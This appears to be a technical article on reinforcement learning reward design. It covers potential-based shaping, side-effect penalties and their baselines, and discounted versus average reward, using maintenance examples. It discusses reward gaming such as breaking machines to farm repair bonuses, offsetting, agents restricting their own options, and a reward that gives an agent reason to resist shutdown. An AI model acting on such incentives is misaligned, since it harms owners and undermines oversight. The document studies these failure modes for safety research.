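F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If Φ is bounded, the discounted total of these added rewards over an endless run is −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Every policy gets the same amount, so their ranking depends only on the original reward. Conversely, the theorem shows that if the designer makes no assumptions about the environment, only added rewards of this form for transitions are certain to preserve the best policies, apart from rescaling the original reward.

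Suppose the balloon is 300 km from its station, the original reward is 1 inside the 50 km circle and 0 outside, and Φ is −d/100, where d is the distance from the station in kilometres. With γ = 0.99, drifting in to 290 km adds 0.129 to the reward and drifting out to 310 km subtracts 0.069, so the agent gets a signal long before it reaches the circle. Loon's reward also does this, but it can rank a balloon that is never in range above one that sometimes is. Potential-based shaping cannot produce that ranking, because F adds the same total to any two flights that start from the same place.

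The fall in drive is closely related to shaping. If Φ = −D, then F = D(s) − γD(s′), and

D(s) − D(s′) = F − (1 − γ)D(s′)

So the homeostatic reward is a shaping term, which doesn't affect the ranking, plus a small state-based cost, which does all the ranking. A designer who put γ into the homeostatic reward, perhaps to match the shaping formula, would remove that cost and make all policies equal. Whether γ belongs in the payment depends on what the agent maximises:

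| Reward per step, if used alone | Under discounting | Under average reward |
|---|---|---|
| −D(s′) | Favours low drive | Favours low drive |
| D(s) − D(s′) | Favours low drive, at 1 − γ of the strength | Same for every policy |
| D(s) − γD(s′) | Same for every policy | Favours high drive, at 1 − γ of the strength |

The bottom right entry shows the problem with copying the discounted formula into an average-reward learner. The balloon that stays at 300 km earns 0.03 per step from F. Under discounting this is harmless, because over an endless run it adds up to the same 3 points that every other flight from that position gets. Under average reward, it is a small but permanent reward for being far away.

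The theorem covers which policies are best but does not guarantee faster learning. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested the effect on learning with agents that could see only the area around them and had to find the single gap in a line of lava. They scored learning from 0 to 1, based on the success rate over the whole of training. The score was 0.56 without shaping and 0.84 with a potential based on the shortest safe path. With a potential based on straight-line distance, which often points into the lava, the score was 0.45, not a statistically detectable change from the score without shaping.

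Shaping also did some harm. On an easier task with a narrower view, 3 of the 10 agents with the shortest-path potential never learned, while all 10 unshaped agents did. In the lava task, the straight-line potential raised the share of early training runs that ended in lava from 22.5% to 53.3%. The potential has to be zero when a run terminates, so an agent that dies far from the goal immediately receives its whole remaining distance as a reward. The discounted total of the shaping rewards is still the same for every run that terminates, but an untrained agent hasn't yet learned this. A balloon that bursts 300 km from its station would similarly get 3 points on its last step.

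Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, found that adding a constant to the potential can change how well shaping works, although in theory it makes no difference. A designer therefore has to test a potential rather than rely on the theorem alone.

Writing a good potential by hand can be hard. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) gets one from a vision language model and improves the potential during training. The theorem still holds if the potential changes over time, provided each shaping reward uses the old potential for the state the agent leaves and the new one for the state it enters. Bahrpeyma warns that learners that store old experience can easily break this rule by updating one of the two potentials in a stored shaping reward but not the other.

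### Shaping under average reward

When the agent maximises average reward and the potential Φ depends only on the state, the designer drops γ and adds Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward. If Φ is bounded, these added terms average zero for every policy, so the ranking of policies depends only on the original reward.

Jiang, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping for Continuing Learning Tasks*, prove a result for potentials that also depend on the action, which lets a designer give advice about what to do as well as where to be. Their payment is

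F = Φ(s′, a*) − Φ(s, a)

Here a is the action the agent took, and a* is the best next action under the original reward. The sum telescopes only if the agent always takes the best action. Otherwise the agent might gain extra reward by choosing low-potential actions, since it would subtract a small number each time and still add the potential of the best next action.

For this reason, Jiang and colleagues guarantee only that the original best policy can be recovered from a particular set of action values, not that the policy with the highest shaped reward is the right one. Each of these values equals the original value minus Φ, so the agent adds Φ back and picks the action with the highest sum. Because the agent doesn't know a* in advance, in practice it uses its current estimate.

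The experiments covered three continuing tasks, with advice written in temporal logic. For a cleaning robot, one piece of advice was to keep a human in view at all times, because people tend to leave rubbish. The method gives a lower potential to actions that might lead to a violation of the advice. Shaping sped up learning in all three tasks. When the advice was imperfect, the shaped agents still learned the best policy, while agents forbidden to violate it did not.

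### When payments for events are useful

Rewarding a repair gives the agent feedback right after the action that earned it, whereas rewarding the machine's condition may give the same reward for hundreds of steps while the machine works. Immediate feedback is most useful early in learning, when the agent has no estimate of what a working machine is worth. Roboticists have often accepted the risk of changing the task to get a more helpful signal. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* observes that most successful robot learning had used simpler shaping rewards, without the guarantee that the task stays the same.

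Rewarding changes in condition can also take less computation than rewarding the condition itself. *Dynamic Repair and Maintenance of Heterogeneous Machines Dispersed on a Network* (2026) considers a repairer who travels between machines. A penalty for the machines' overall condition must be summed over every damaged machine, whereas the equivalent reward for repairs depends only on the machine the repairer is at, and is zero during travel. This made it easier to derive a simple rule for choosing where to go next. Rewarding repairs carries little risk if the repairer can't damage the machines or make them wear out faster.

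Sometimes the designer can observe only events, such as the failures and repairs recorded in a machine's fault log. If the log records both reliably, the designer can still reward the condition, because the machine was working from each repair until the next failure. A repair at 9:00 followed by a failure at 17:00 means eight hours of working time.

A maintenance task has nothing to finish, so the designer wants to reward the agent at every step. Advice about achievement tasks, which do end, can therefore be misleading here. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that a bonus at every step may encourage an agent to delay finishing. It adds that a one-time milestone bonus avoids this but can still change which behaviour the agent prefers.

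The safest way to keep a large reward for repairs is to combine a state-based reward with a shaping term. Suppose the machine earns 1 per working step, and the designer sets the potential Φ to 50 when it works and 0 when it is broken. With γ = 0.99, the shaping term adds 49.5 for a repair and subtracts 50 for a breakdown and 0.5 for each working step. The agent gets a strong signal when it repairs the machine, and its best policy is still to keep the machine working rather than break it to collect repair rewards.

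If the designer can detect repairs but not breakdowns, they can also add a small, plain repair bonus to the state-based reward. In the machine example, each deliberate breakdown loses the agent one working step, so with any bonus below 1 it earns more by not breaking the machine on purpose. More generally, the bonus has to be smaller than the reward lost in the shortest outage the agent can cause. If a program earns 1 point per second while a service is running and can restart it in three seconds, a bonus of 2 points per restart is safe, but with a bonus of 5 the program would gain by crashing the service.

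## Stopping the agent from undoing its own work

An oversized restart bonus gives an agent a reason to undo its own work, and a safeguard can do the same. A reward for keeping a server room cool leaves out nearly everything else in the building, so a cautious designer may add an impact penalty, which reduces the agent's reward when it changes the world relative to a baseline. In a maintenance task, the condition the agent maintains is itself such a change. The room would be hot without the agent, so the penalty partly punishes the agent for keeping it cool.

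### The vase on the conveyor belt

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, illustrate the problem with a vase on a conveyor belt. The vase breaks if it reaches the end of the belt, and the agent earns a one-time reward for lifting it off. At every step the agent's total reward is

r − β × d(s, s′)

Here r is the task reward, s is the actual state, s′ is the baseline state, d measures the distance between the two states, and β is the weight of the penalty for that distance.

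Suppose the baseline is the world in which the agent never acted, where the vase breaks at step 4. The run lasts 20 steps. Lifting the vase earns 50 points, but the agent loses 1 point for each step after step 4 that the vase is still intact. If the agent lifts the vase off and leaves it there, it loses 16 points and ends with 34. It would end with 46 if it instead put the vase back after lifting it off, because the vase would break at step 8 and the agent would lose only 4 points.

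This is called offsetting, because the agent undoes the effects of its own earlier actions. It keeps the reward for lifting the vase whether or not it puts the vase back, so any penalty above zero makes putting it back worthwhile, unless the extra movement reduces the agent's reward by more than the penalty it avoids.

### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. It works if only the agent changes the world. Otherwise the agent has a reason to interfere with people and natural processes. In another example from Krakovna and colleagues, a sushi dish travels along a belt towards a customer who will eat it. The agent only has to reach a goal square, but it first takes the dish off the belt because eating the sushi can't be undone.

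Measuring the penalty from the starting state has some appeal when the condition to be maintained already holds at the start, because the penalty then applies whenever the condition fails. But it also applies when staff install new servers, which gives the agent a reason to stop them.

The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. The vase calculation uses this baseline, which can give the agent a reason to undo its own work, a problem called offsetting.

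The stepwise inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it off, so the penalty drops to zero. Putting the vase back would add a new penalty.

Comparing only the present states misses delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it lands, it would have broken no matter what the agent did on the latest step. Designers therefore add inaction rollouts, which predict what would happen if the agent did nothing from now on. They run one rollout from the actual state and one from the baseline state, and penalize the agent for the difference.

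| Baseline | State it describes | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | The agent blocks changes by others |
| Inaction since the start | The world if the agent had never acted | The agent undoes the results of its task |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped its latest action | The agent has no reason to clean up after itself |

The choice of baseline matters a great deal for the machine that breaks down. Suppose the designer gives the agent 1 point per repair. Without a penalty, the best policy is to break the machine and repair it over and over. The inaction baseline compares the machine with one that nobody repairs, which soon stays broken for good, so the agent receives a penalty of b for every step the machine works. A policy of repairing only natural breakdowns then averages 0.048 − 0.952b per step, while a policy of deliberately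 breaking and repairing the machine averages 0.5 − 0.5b. The first policy receives the larger penalty because it keeps the machine working more of the time.

With the stepwise baseline, the agent loses c in reward whenever its action leaves the machine in a different state than waiting would have. The honest policy is penalized only for repairs and averages 0.048 × (1 − c). The breaker is penalized on nearly every step and averages 0.5 − 0.975c. The honest policy is best for any c between about 0.49 and 1, so the stepwise baseline does stop the agent from farming repairs here. When c is above 1, no repair is worth making because the penalty exceeds the reward.

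### Gridworld experiments on relative reachability

To measure the distance between two states, Krakovna and colleagues look at what the agent could still bring about from each. The reachability R(x; y) of state y from state x is γ_r raised to the power N, where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y and γ_r is a discount factor of at most 1. Relative reachability is then

d(s, s′) = the average over all states y of max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

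The agent is penalized for options it has lost relative to the baseline, but not for options it has gained. The paper compares this penalty with two other measures. Unreachability is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline state. Attainable utility measures how much the agent's ability to earn a set of other rewards has changed.

They tested combinations of baseline and measure on gridworlds, small boards on which the agent moves one square at a time. Each agent trained for 10,000 runs, exploring less and less over the first 9,000 and not at all after that. A performance score that the agent never saw recorded whether it behaved as the designer wanted. For each combination, the researchers tried eight values of β from 0.1 to 300, kept the one with the best score, and averaged the results over 20 random seeds. With relative reachability and γ_r at 0.99, the agents behaved as follows:

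| Environment | Starting state | Inaction since the start | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi: reach a goal near the belt | Takes the sushi | Good | Good |
| Vase: lift the vase off the belt | Good | Puts the vase back | Good |
| Box: push a box aside to reach a goal | Good | Good | Good |

In the box environment, the shortest route pushes the box permanently into a corner, and a slightly longer one pushes it somewhere recoverable. The agent can't return exactly to the starting state after either push, so the unreachability measure gives both the maximum penalty. Agents trained with that measure chose the corner under every baseline.

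In the vase environment, an agent with no penalty scored 0.98 out of 1, so the penalty itself caused the offsetting. The offsetting also depended on details of the measure. With γ_r = 1, relative reachability produced no offsetting, even under the inaction baseline. Lifting the vase removes no options and so incurs no penalty, because the agent can always put an intact vase back and let it break. Counting gained options as well as lost ones made the agents put the vase back again.

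The researchers tuned β on the hidden score, so a combination failed only if none of the eight values worked, which is fairly strong evidence against it. Success is weaker evidence, because a designer who could compute the hidden score would have little need for the penalty. The agents also had a perfect simulator of inaction. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* acknowledges that the exact measure is impractical in anything more complex than a gridworld because it compares all pairs of states.

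Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues made the method somewhat more practical in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020). They reward the agent for remaining able to complete possible future tasks, but count only tasks that would also be possible if it had done nothing. In a deterministic environment, this creates the same incentives as relative reachability. A small neural network can estimate the reward, though not perfectly. In a puzzle with three boxes and three coins, agents caused 3 side effects per run without the extra reward and about 1 with the estimated version. In the sushi environment, agents with the estimated version interfered 0.64 times per run without the do-nothing baseline and 0.05 times with it.

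### When offsetting is wanted

The stepwise baseline did best in the 2018 experiments, but the 2020 paper argues against it with an example. An agent opens the front door to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The designer wants the agent to close the door behind it, which is a form of offsetting.

With the stepwise baseline and inaction rollouts, the agent is penalized when it opens the door, because the rollout predicts that the wind will break the vase. The penalty is the same whether or not the agent closes the door afterwards, because the vase breaks by default once the door is open. The inaction baseline is the state in which the agent is still at home with the door shut and the vase intact. Compared with that state, a broken vase would be penalized at every later step, so the agent has a reason to close the door.

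Krakovna has a similar example about a car that must drive along a straight road. Once the agent accelerates, the car keeps moving at a constant speed if the agent does nothing. The road leads to a red light where a pedestrian is crossing. The rollout penalizes the agent for the collision when it accelerates. After that, running the light is the default, so braking would probably incur a penalty. Under the inaction baseline, the car never left and the pedestrian is unharmed, so the agent has a reason to stop.

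Whether the designer wants an effect undone depends on whether it is the task's goal or a means to it. Opening the door is a means of getting to the store, whereas saving the vase from the belt is the goal. Likewise, a cooling agent that opens a valve to refill a tank should close it again, but it should not heat the room back up. The inaction baseline gives the agent a reason to undo both kinds of effect, and the stepwise baseline removes that reason in both cases.

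### Paying for as long as the vase is intact

Krakovna and colleagues suggest a solution in an appendix to the 2020 paper. The designer uses the inaction baseline, which encourages every kind of offsetting, and relies on the task reward to keep the agent from undoing the task's intended effects. The designer gives 1 point for every step in which the vase is intact, rather than a single reward for lifting it. A maintenance task needs this kind of state-based reward anyway.

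The protection fails if the penalty for deviating from the baseline is too large. Let b be the penalty per step for an intact vase when the baseline vase is broken. Keeping the vase safe then earns 1 − b per step, and letting it break earns 0. If b is 0.6, the agent gains 0.4 per step by leaving the vase where it is, but if b is 1.5, it loses 0.5 per step and does better to put the vase back.

An agent that has learned that each extra step with the vase intact brings more penalty than reward would not lift the vase in the first place. This is an advantage over the one-time reward, because an agent that does nothing when the penalty is too high is easier to notice in a test than one that does the job and then undoes it.

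The size of b depends on both β and the distance measure. Suppose the measure is relative reachability with γ_r = 0.99, and the agent would need 5 extra steps to put the vase back and let it break. The reachability of each state in which the vase is broken then falls by up to 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 0.05. If those are half of all states, the distance is at most 0.025, and b stays below 1 for any β up to about 40. If the measure also counts gained options, nearly every state in which the vase is intact adds to the distance. The distance rises to roughly 0.5, and b exceeds 1 once β exceeds about 2.

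Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, raise three objections to the proposal. First, a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore real side effects. Second, many tasks have no distinct completed state. Third, an agent that keeps receiving reward after the job is done has a reason to resist shutdown.

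The objection about completion has little force for maintenance tasks, because the designer can usually check the condition at every step. The objection about the size of the reward is more serious, to a degree that depends on the baseline. Suppose a cooling agent can raise its time in the band by one percentage point by permanently ruining a neighbouring storeroom. With γ = 0.996, this adds 0.01 to the reward per step, or 2.5 in total. The stepwise baseline penalizes the agent for the storeroom only once, so the penalty must exceed 2.5 to deter it. A discount factor closer to 1 requires a larger penalty, and under average reward no one-time penalty is enough, because its effect on the average shrinks to zero. The inaction baseline applies the penalty at every step, so anything above 0.01 per step is enough however long the agent runs.

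Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, encountered this imbalance. They used a stepwise penalty and let runs continue after the agent reached its goal, so it could collect many steps of reward for the same penalty. To compensate, they multiplied the task reward by 1 − γ, which was 0.004 in their experiments.

The state-based proposal itself rests on argument. The experiments in the 2020 paper test for side effects and interference, but not for offsetting.

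### Restarting the baseline at each reward

Sometimes the designer can reward only events, such as the vase leaving the belt. Krakovna's fallback for this case is to restart the inaction baseline whenever the agent receives a reward. The baseline is then the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing since its last reward.

In the vase example, the agent receives its reward for lifting the vase, and the baseline restarts with the vase safe beside the belt. The agent is now penalized for putting the vase back, but not for leaving it there. The method also handles the door example correctly, because the agent receives no reward until it reaches the store, and until then the baseline is still the house with its door shut. To catch harm that shows up only after a restart, the designer has to add inaction rollouts at each restart and at the end of the run.

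The fallback requires sparse rewards with no shaping terms. If the agent earns a reward at every step, the baseline restarts at every step and becomes the stepwise baseline, so the agent again has no reason to close the door. A designer therefore cannot combine the fallback with a state-based reward for a maintenance task. It could suit an agent that earns a reward for each repair, but only if the penalty for breakdowns between repairs is larger than that reward.

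### Consequences that the reward leaves out

Rewarding the condition protects only what the designer has written into the reward. As Lindner and colleagues observe, the consequences of a task are often the reason for doing it, and nobody can list them all. For example, the reward for cooling a server room may be based on temperature, but the owner wants the room cool so that the servers keep running. In the inaction baseline, the room overheats and the servers fail. An agent that keeps the room cool and switches the servers off gets the full temperature reward, moves closer to the baseline, and has less heat to remove.

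Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal graph, a diagram of which things cause which others. The agent would be free to offset anything except the consequences of reaching the goal. In the server room, the servers keep running because the air is cool, so the agent could not shut them down. It could still close the refill valve, since the cool air is not what caused the valve to be open. This approach requires somebody to draw the graph, and Lindner and colleagues develop it only for tasks with a goal state. They leave tasks that accumulate reward over time, which include maintenance tasks, as an open problem.

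### Agents that restrict their own options

Relative reachability and attainable utility both measure what the agent could do if it tried. This can give the agent a reason to limit its own future choices (time-inconsistency). Suppose the penalty is based on the agent's ability to reach a red button, measured as 0.9ⁿ when the button is n steps away. The agent starts 7 steps from the button, passes within 1 step of it on the way to its goal, and ends up 7 steps away again. Under the stepwise baseline, the penalties for approaching and then leaving the button total about 0.84. If the agent can first permanently prevent itself from reaching the button, it incurs one penalty of about 0.48 and none afterwards.

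The agent would never have gone to the button anyway, so the lock only reduces its penalty. In a maintenance task, such a lock could do harm. A cooling agent might give up access to an emergency valve to avoid small penalties for being able to use it, and then need the valve in a heatwave.

Critics first raised this objection against the stepwise baseline, but it also applies to the other two. It arises because the measure assumes the agent would act optimally in pursuit of other goals, so the agent can change the measure by changing what it is able to do. A penalty on physical quantities, such as the temperature of the neighbouring rooms, gives the agent no reason to do this, but the designer then has to choose the quantities by hand, which relative reachability was meant to avoid.

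### What doing nothing means after five years

Both inaction baselines depend on a prediction of what would happen if the agent did nothing. This is easy to predict for a vase on a conveyor belt. For an agent that has cooled a building for five years, the baseline is the same building after five years without the agent's cooling. The literature defines inaction in two ways, which lead to very different outcomes for a long-running agent. If the agent was switched on but sat idle, the servers would have failed in the first summer and the tenants would have left. If nobody ever switched the agent on, the owner would presumably have bought a different cooling system.

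Small differences also grow over time. Lindner and colleagues warn that in chaotic environments almost any action leads to a different future from inaction. The agent then faces large penalties for ordinary behaviour and may earn the most reward by doing nothing. Better prediction makes this worse, because the agent foresees more of the differences. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes instead of two particular histories, an idea Armstrong and Levinstein proposed in 2017.

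Even if an agent could perfectly predict what would have happened without its actions, restoring that state might not be good. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, argue that some short-term offsetting is desirable, as when a robot closes a door it has opened, but that reversing changes made long ago can do severe harm because people have since made decisions that rely on them. They consider a compromise in which the agent chooses a plan for a fixed number of steps and compares it with inaction over the same period. With a one-day window, a cooling agent would have a reason to close a valve it opened today but none to reverse last year's changes. However, the penalty would not cover effects that appear after the window ends.

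The stepwise baseline needs only a short prediction, but for a controller it often predicts a disaster. If an agent driving on a winding road does nothing for a moment, the car crashes. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* notes that the agent would then receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. Krakovna and colleagues hold that the baseline should describe what happens by default, good or bad, because the agent does not cause those outcomes. But Lindner and colleagues want the baseline to be a safe policy, and say that finding one for continuous control is an open problem that must be solved before anyone can use these penalties there.

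For maintenance tasks, Lindner and colleagues seem to have the stronger argument. The owner has put the agent in charge of the room and removed whatever did the job before, so the agent is partly responsible for what happens when it does nothing. The task reward covers overheating but not the other damage an idle agent would allow.

Work since 2022 has mostly refined the existing tools. Turner and colleagues propose judging penalties by how well the agent would do if its owner revealed the true objective only later. They corrected agents at step 10 and scored them on 1,000 random objectives. Agents with an attainable-utility penalty beat agents without one on 78% of the objectives in one gridworld, but on only 49% in another. They write that the choice of baseline "remains more of an art than a science". *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*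 (2025) still uses the stepwise baseline, partly because it penalizes each action only once, though this also means the penalty gives the agent no reason to close a door it has opened.

*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that researchers have mostly looked for side effects of language-model agents when evaluating finished systems. Newer proposals for controlling such agents tend to replace inaction as the reference point with a default that somebody chooses. For instance, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) compares each action with a designated cautious one, such as doing nothing or deferring. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a related reference point, the expected performance of an agent that always delegates to a human, which comes from a 2021 blog post by Kosoy.

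*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) gives each action its own default. The default for sending an email is saving a draft, and the default for paying an invoice is drafting the payment for approval. The agent's operator pays for the risk that an action adds over its default. A contract fixes the defaults in advance, so the operator cannot pick a convenient one after seeing the price. This works well for actions that can wait, but a cooling agent that only drafts a request to open a valve may let the room overheat.

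A better default for that agent would be the ordinary thermostat it replaced. If the thermostat would keep the room in its band 90% of the time, a cool room differs from the baseline in only about one step in ten, so the penalty seldom conflicts with the task. The servers also keep running in the baseline, which removes most of the reason to switch them off. The designer still needs a model of how the thermostat would have behaved, but the thermostat is simple and has years of records. However, the penalty would not cover any harm that the thermostat would also have done, such as wasting power on an empty room.

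## Choosing between discounted and average reward

Discounting and averaging both turn an endless stream of rewards into a finite score. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, define them as follows for a policy π that starts in state s:

v(π, s) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …]

g(π, s) = the limit of E[R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T]/T as T grows

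E means the expected value. The first number is the discounted value, and the second is the average reward, or gain. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its size, and a reward 1,000 steps away counts for 0.004%. Under average reward, all steps count equally, so the rewards in any finite stretch don't affect the average.

### An overhaul that takes ten steps

Suppose a worn machine earns 1 point per step. Policy A leaves it as it is. Policy B overhauls it, which earns nothing for 10 steps and then 1.2 points per step forever. The discounted value is 1/(1 − γ) for A and 1.2γ¹⁰/(1 − γ) for B.

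| Criterion | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted, γ = 0.9 | 10 | 4.2 |
| Discounted, γ = 0.99 | 100 | 108.5 |
| Average reward | 1 | 1.2 |

The agent prefers B only if γ is above about 0.982, the value at which 1.2γ¹⁰ = 1. Without discounting, B's total reward matches A's after 60 steps and is higher from then on. A designer who picks γ = 0.9 to make training easier therefore also decides against the overhaul, probably without noticing.

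Preventive maintenance generally lowers reward now and raises it later, so discounting reduces its value. Even if the improvement lasts for ever, a ten-step job has to raise output by 10.6% to be worth doing at γ = 0.99, and by 187% at γ = 0.9.

In practice, improvements wear off. Suppose the overhaul's effect lasts L steps, after which the machine earns 1 point per step again. An agent that repeats the overhaul whenever the effect wears off averages 1.2L/(L + 10) points per step, which is more than 1 if L is above 50. For a discounted agent with γ = 0.99, the overhaul is worthwhile only if L is above about 75. If the effect lasts 60 steps, this agent never overhauls the machine, although regular overhauls would raise its output by almost 3%.

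The right discount factor also depends on the length of a step. If a controller acts once a minute with γ = 0.99, a reward 100 minutes away counts for 37% of its value. If its engineers switch to one-second steps and keep the same γ, a reward only 100 seconds away is discounted that much. They would need a γ of about 0.99983 to keep the original trade-off.

### How the two criteria are related

When a policy's average reward is the same from every starting state, its discounted value splits into three parts:

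v(π, s) = g(π)/(1 − γ) + h(π, s) + e

The term h is the bias, the total amount by which the rewards from state s onwards exceed or fall short of the average. The remainder e shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1. Policy B averages 1.2 per step but earns 0 on each of its first 10 steps, so its bias at the start is 10 × (0 − 1.2) = −12.

| γ | g/(1 − γ) | Bias | Remainder | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
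| 0.9 | 12 | −12 | 4.18 | 4.18 |
| 0.99 | 120 | −12 | 0.53 | 108.53 |
| 0.999 | 1,200 | −12 | 0.05 | 1,188.05 |

Only the bias and the remainder depend on the state. Halfway through the overhaul, with five idle steps left, the bias is −6 and the average is still 1.2. As γ approaches 1, the average term grows without limit while the bias stays fixed, so the policy with the higher average eventually has the higher discounted value.

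### Does discounting define an objective?

*Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) argues that discounting is the wrong formulation for continuing tasks in which the agent can only approximate its policy. Under the usual definition, a policy is optimal if its discounted value is at least as high as every other policy's from every state. Bellman and Dreyfus proved in 1959 that such a policy exists if the agent can choose its action separately in each state. Most real problems have too many states for that, so the agent uses something more compact, such as a neural network, which cannot represent every policy. The best policy it can represent may then differ from one starting state to another, in which case none of the policies it can represent is optimal.

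A heater with a single setting shows the problem. Suppose each step is a day or a night, γ is 0.9, and the agent must pick one setting and keep it:

| Setting | Reward by day | Reward by night | Value from morning | Value from evening | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 0 | 5.26 | 4.74 | 0.50 |
| High | 0 | 1.1 | 5.21 | 5.79 | 0.55 |

An agent that could change the setting would use low by day and high by night, which is best whether it starts in the morning or the evening. If it has to keep one setting, low is better when it starts in the morning and high is better when it starts in the evening.

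The designer could settle this by scoring policies only from the agent's starting state. The heater's setting for the next ten years would then depend on the time of day somebody switched it on. Naik and colleagues object that this gives too much weight to the early part of the agent's life, and that the agent may never return to its starting state.

Another option is to weight each state's value by how often the policy visits that state. For the low setting, the weighted value is (5.26 + 4.74)/2 = 5, and multiplying by 1 − γ gives 0.5, which is the average reward, g. The same relationship holds for any γ. If the starting state follows the policy's long-run distribution, so does every later state, and the expected reward at each step is g. The discounted total is then g(1 + γ + γ² + …) = g/(1 − γ), which ranks policies the same way g does.

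Naik and colleagues warn against concluding that discounted algorithms therefore maximise average reward whatever the discount factor. A common algorithm such as Q-learning picks the action with the highest discounted value in each state it reaches, which is different from maximising the weighted value over all states. The discount factor still changes what such an agent does, as in the overhaul example.

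### Raising the discount factor

One response is to choose a γ close enough to 1. In *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) prove that every problem with finitely many states and actions has a critical value of γ, called the Blackwell discount factor, above which every discounted-optimal policy also has the highest average reward. For the choice between A and B, this value is 0.982.

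Their theorem assumes that the agent can represent every policy, but a high γ also helps when the agent must approximate. The heater's high setting is better from both morning and evening once γ exceeds 0.909. In general, if the available policies have different averages, and these don't depend on the starting state, the gap in g/(1 − γ) outweighs any difference in bias as γ approaches 1. Policies with equal averages remain a problem. If the high setting earned 1 by night instead of 1.1, both settings would average 0.5, and the morning and evening rankings would disagree at every γ below 1. So the objection matters most when γ is too low, and in practice it is hard to know how high γ needs to be.

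Grand-Clément and Petrik give a formula for a safe value of γ, based on the number of states and the precision of the probabilities and rewards. The formula is extremely cautious. For the two-state machine that fails with probability 0.05 and earns 1 point per working step, it gives 1 − γ of about 10⁻²⁷, so small that γ rounds to 1 in ordinary 64-bit arithmetic. Any γ above 0 is enough for this machine, because keeping it working is best both now and later.

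A designer also cannot simply raise γ until the best policy stops changing. In one of their examples, an agent chooses once between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 6 after one step followed by a loss of 8 after two. The immediate reward is better when γ is below 0.25 or above 0.5, and the delayed reward is better in between. They prove that the better of two policies can switch any number of times as γ rises.

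Dewanto and Gallagher explain why discounting also makes learning easier. Each full update of the value estimates multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so cutting the error tenfold takes at most 22 updates at γ = 0.9, 230 at 0.99 and about 2,300 at 0.999. Basic value iteration, which repeats these updates, may never converge without discounting. A lower γ also makes the estimates less noisy, because they depend less on distant events, but biases them as estimates of long-run performance. Discounted theory applies whatever the structure of the environment, whereas average-reward methods require knowledge or assumptions about which states the agent can reach from which others.

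One can treat the discount factor γ as a setting of the learning algorithm and judge the result by average reward. Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, study an agent that samples each action in each state n times, builds a model from the samples and plans with it. They show that, with a suitable γ, the agent needs the fewest samples possible, up to a constant factor, to come within a given distance of the best average reward. The right planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), grows with the square root of n, so an agent with four times as much data should plan twice as far ahead.

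This formula is hard to use for setting γ in practice because it requires a bound on how much the best policy's bias varies between states, which the designer rarely knows. The constants are also loose. For the two-state machine at 95% confidence, the guarantee is too weak to be useful until the agent has about 4.4 million samples of each action in each state. Zurek and Chen also analyse planning without a discount, which doesn't require this bound. Its guarantee depends instead on the time the agent needs to get from any state to any other, which is at least as large as the variation in bias and can be much larger.

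The discount factor can represent a real chance that the task will end. If a machine has a 1% chance per step of permanent shutdown for reasons the agent can't influence, its expected total reward equals its discounted value at γ = 0.99. An owner who expects to scrap the worn machine within about 20 steps is right to skip the overhaul. Dewanto and Gallagher note that a fixed γ may be inaccurate if the chance of termination depends on the state or the agent's actions.

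### Losses that average reward ignores

Suppose a third policy carries out the same overhaul as B but ruins equipment worth 500 points. It still averages 1.2 per step, because a one-time loss of any finite size doesn't affect the long-run average. Boone and Tuynman (2025), in *Towards Blackwell Optimality*, call average reward "often too asymptotic" for this reason.

In *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2023) propose average reward, with a limit on computation, as the objective for agents that learn over a long lifetime. They point out that such an agent loses nothing important by forgetting information that will never be useful again. That is sensible when memory is limited, but the agent has to know what will recur.

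Bias optimality solves part of this problem. Among the policies with the highest average reward, it selects those with the highest bias from every state. The ordinary overhaul has a bias of −12 and the destructive one about −512, so the criterion selects the ordinary one.

Two policies with the same average reward can also have the same bias, for example if each loses 3 points once, one today and the other next week. Blackwell optimality breaks such ties by requiring a policy to have the highest discounted value for every γ close enough to 1, which favours the later loss. Every finite problem has at least one Blackwell-optimal policy, and such a policy is also optimal for average reward and bias. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the idea to language models that reason before they answer, seeking the policy with the shortest responses among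 those with the highest success rate.

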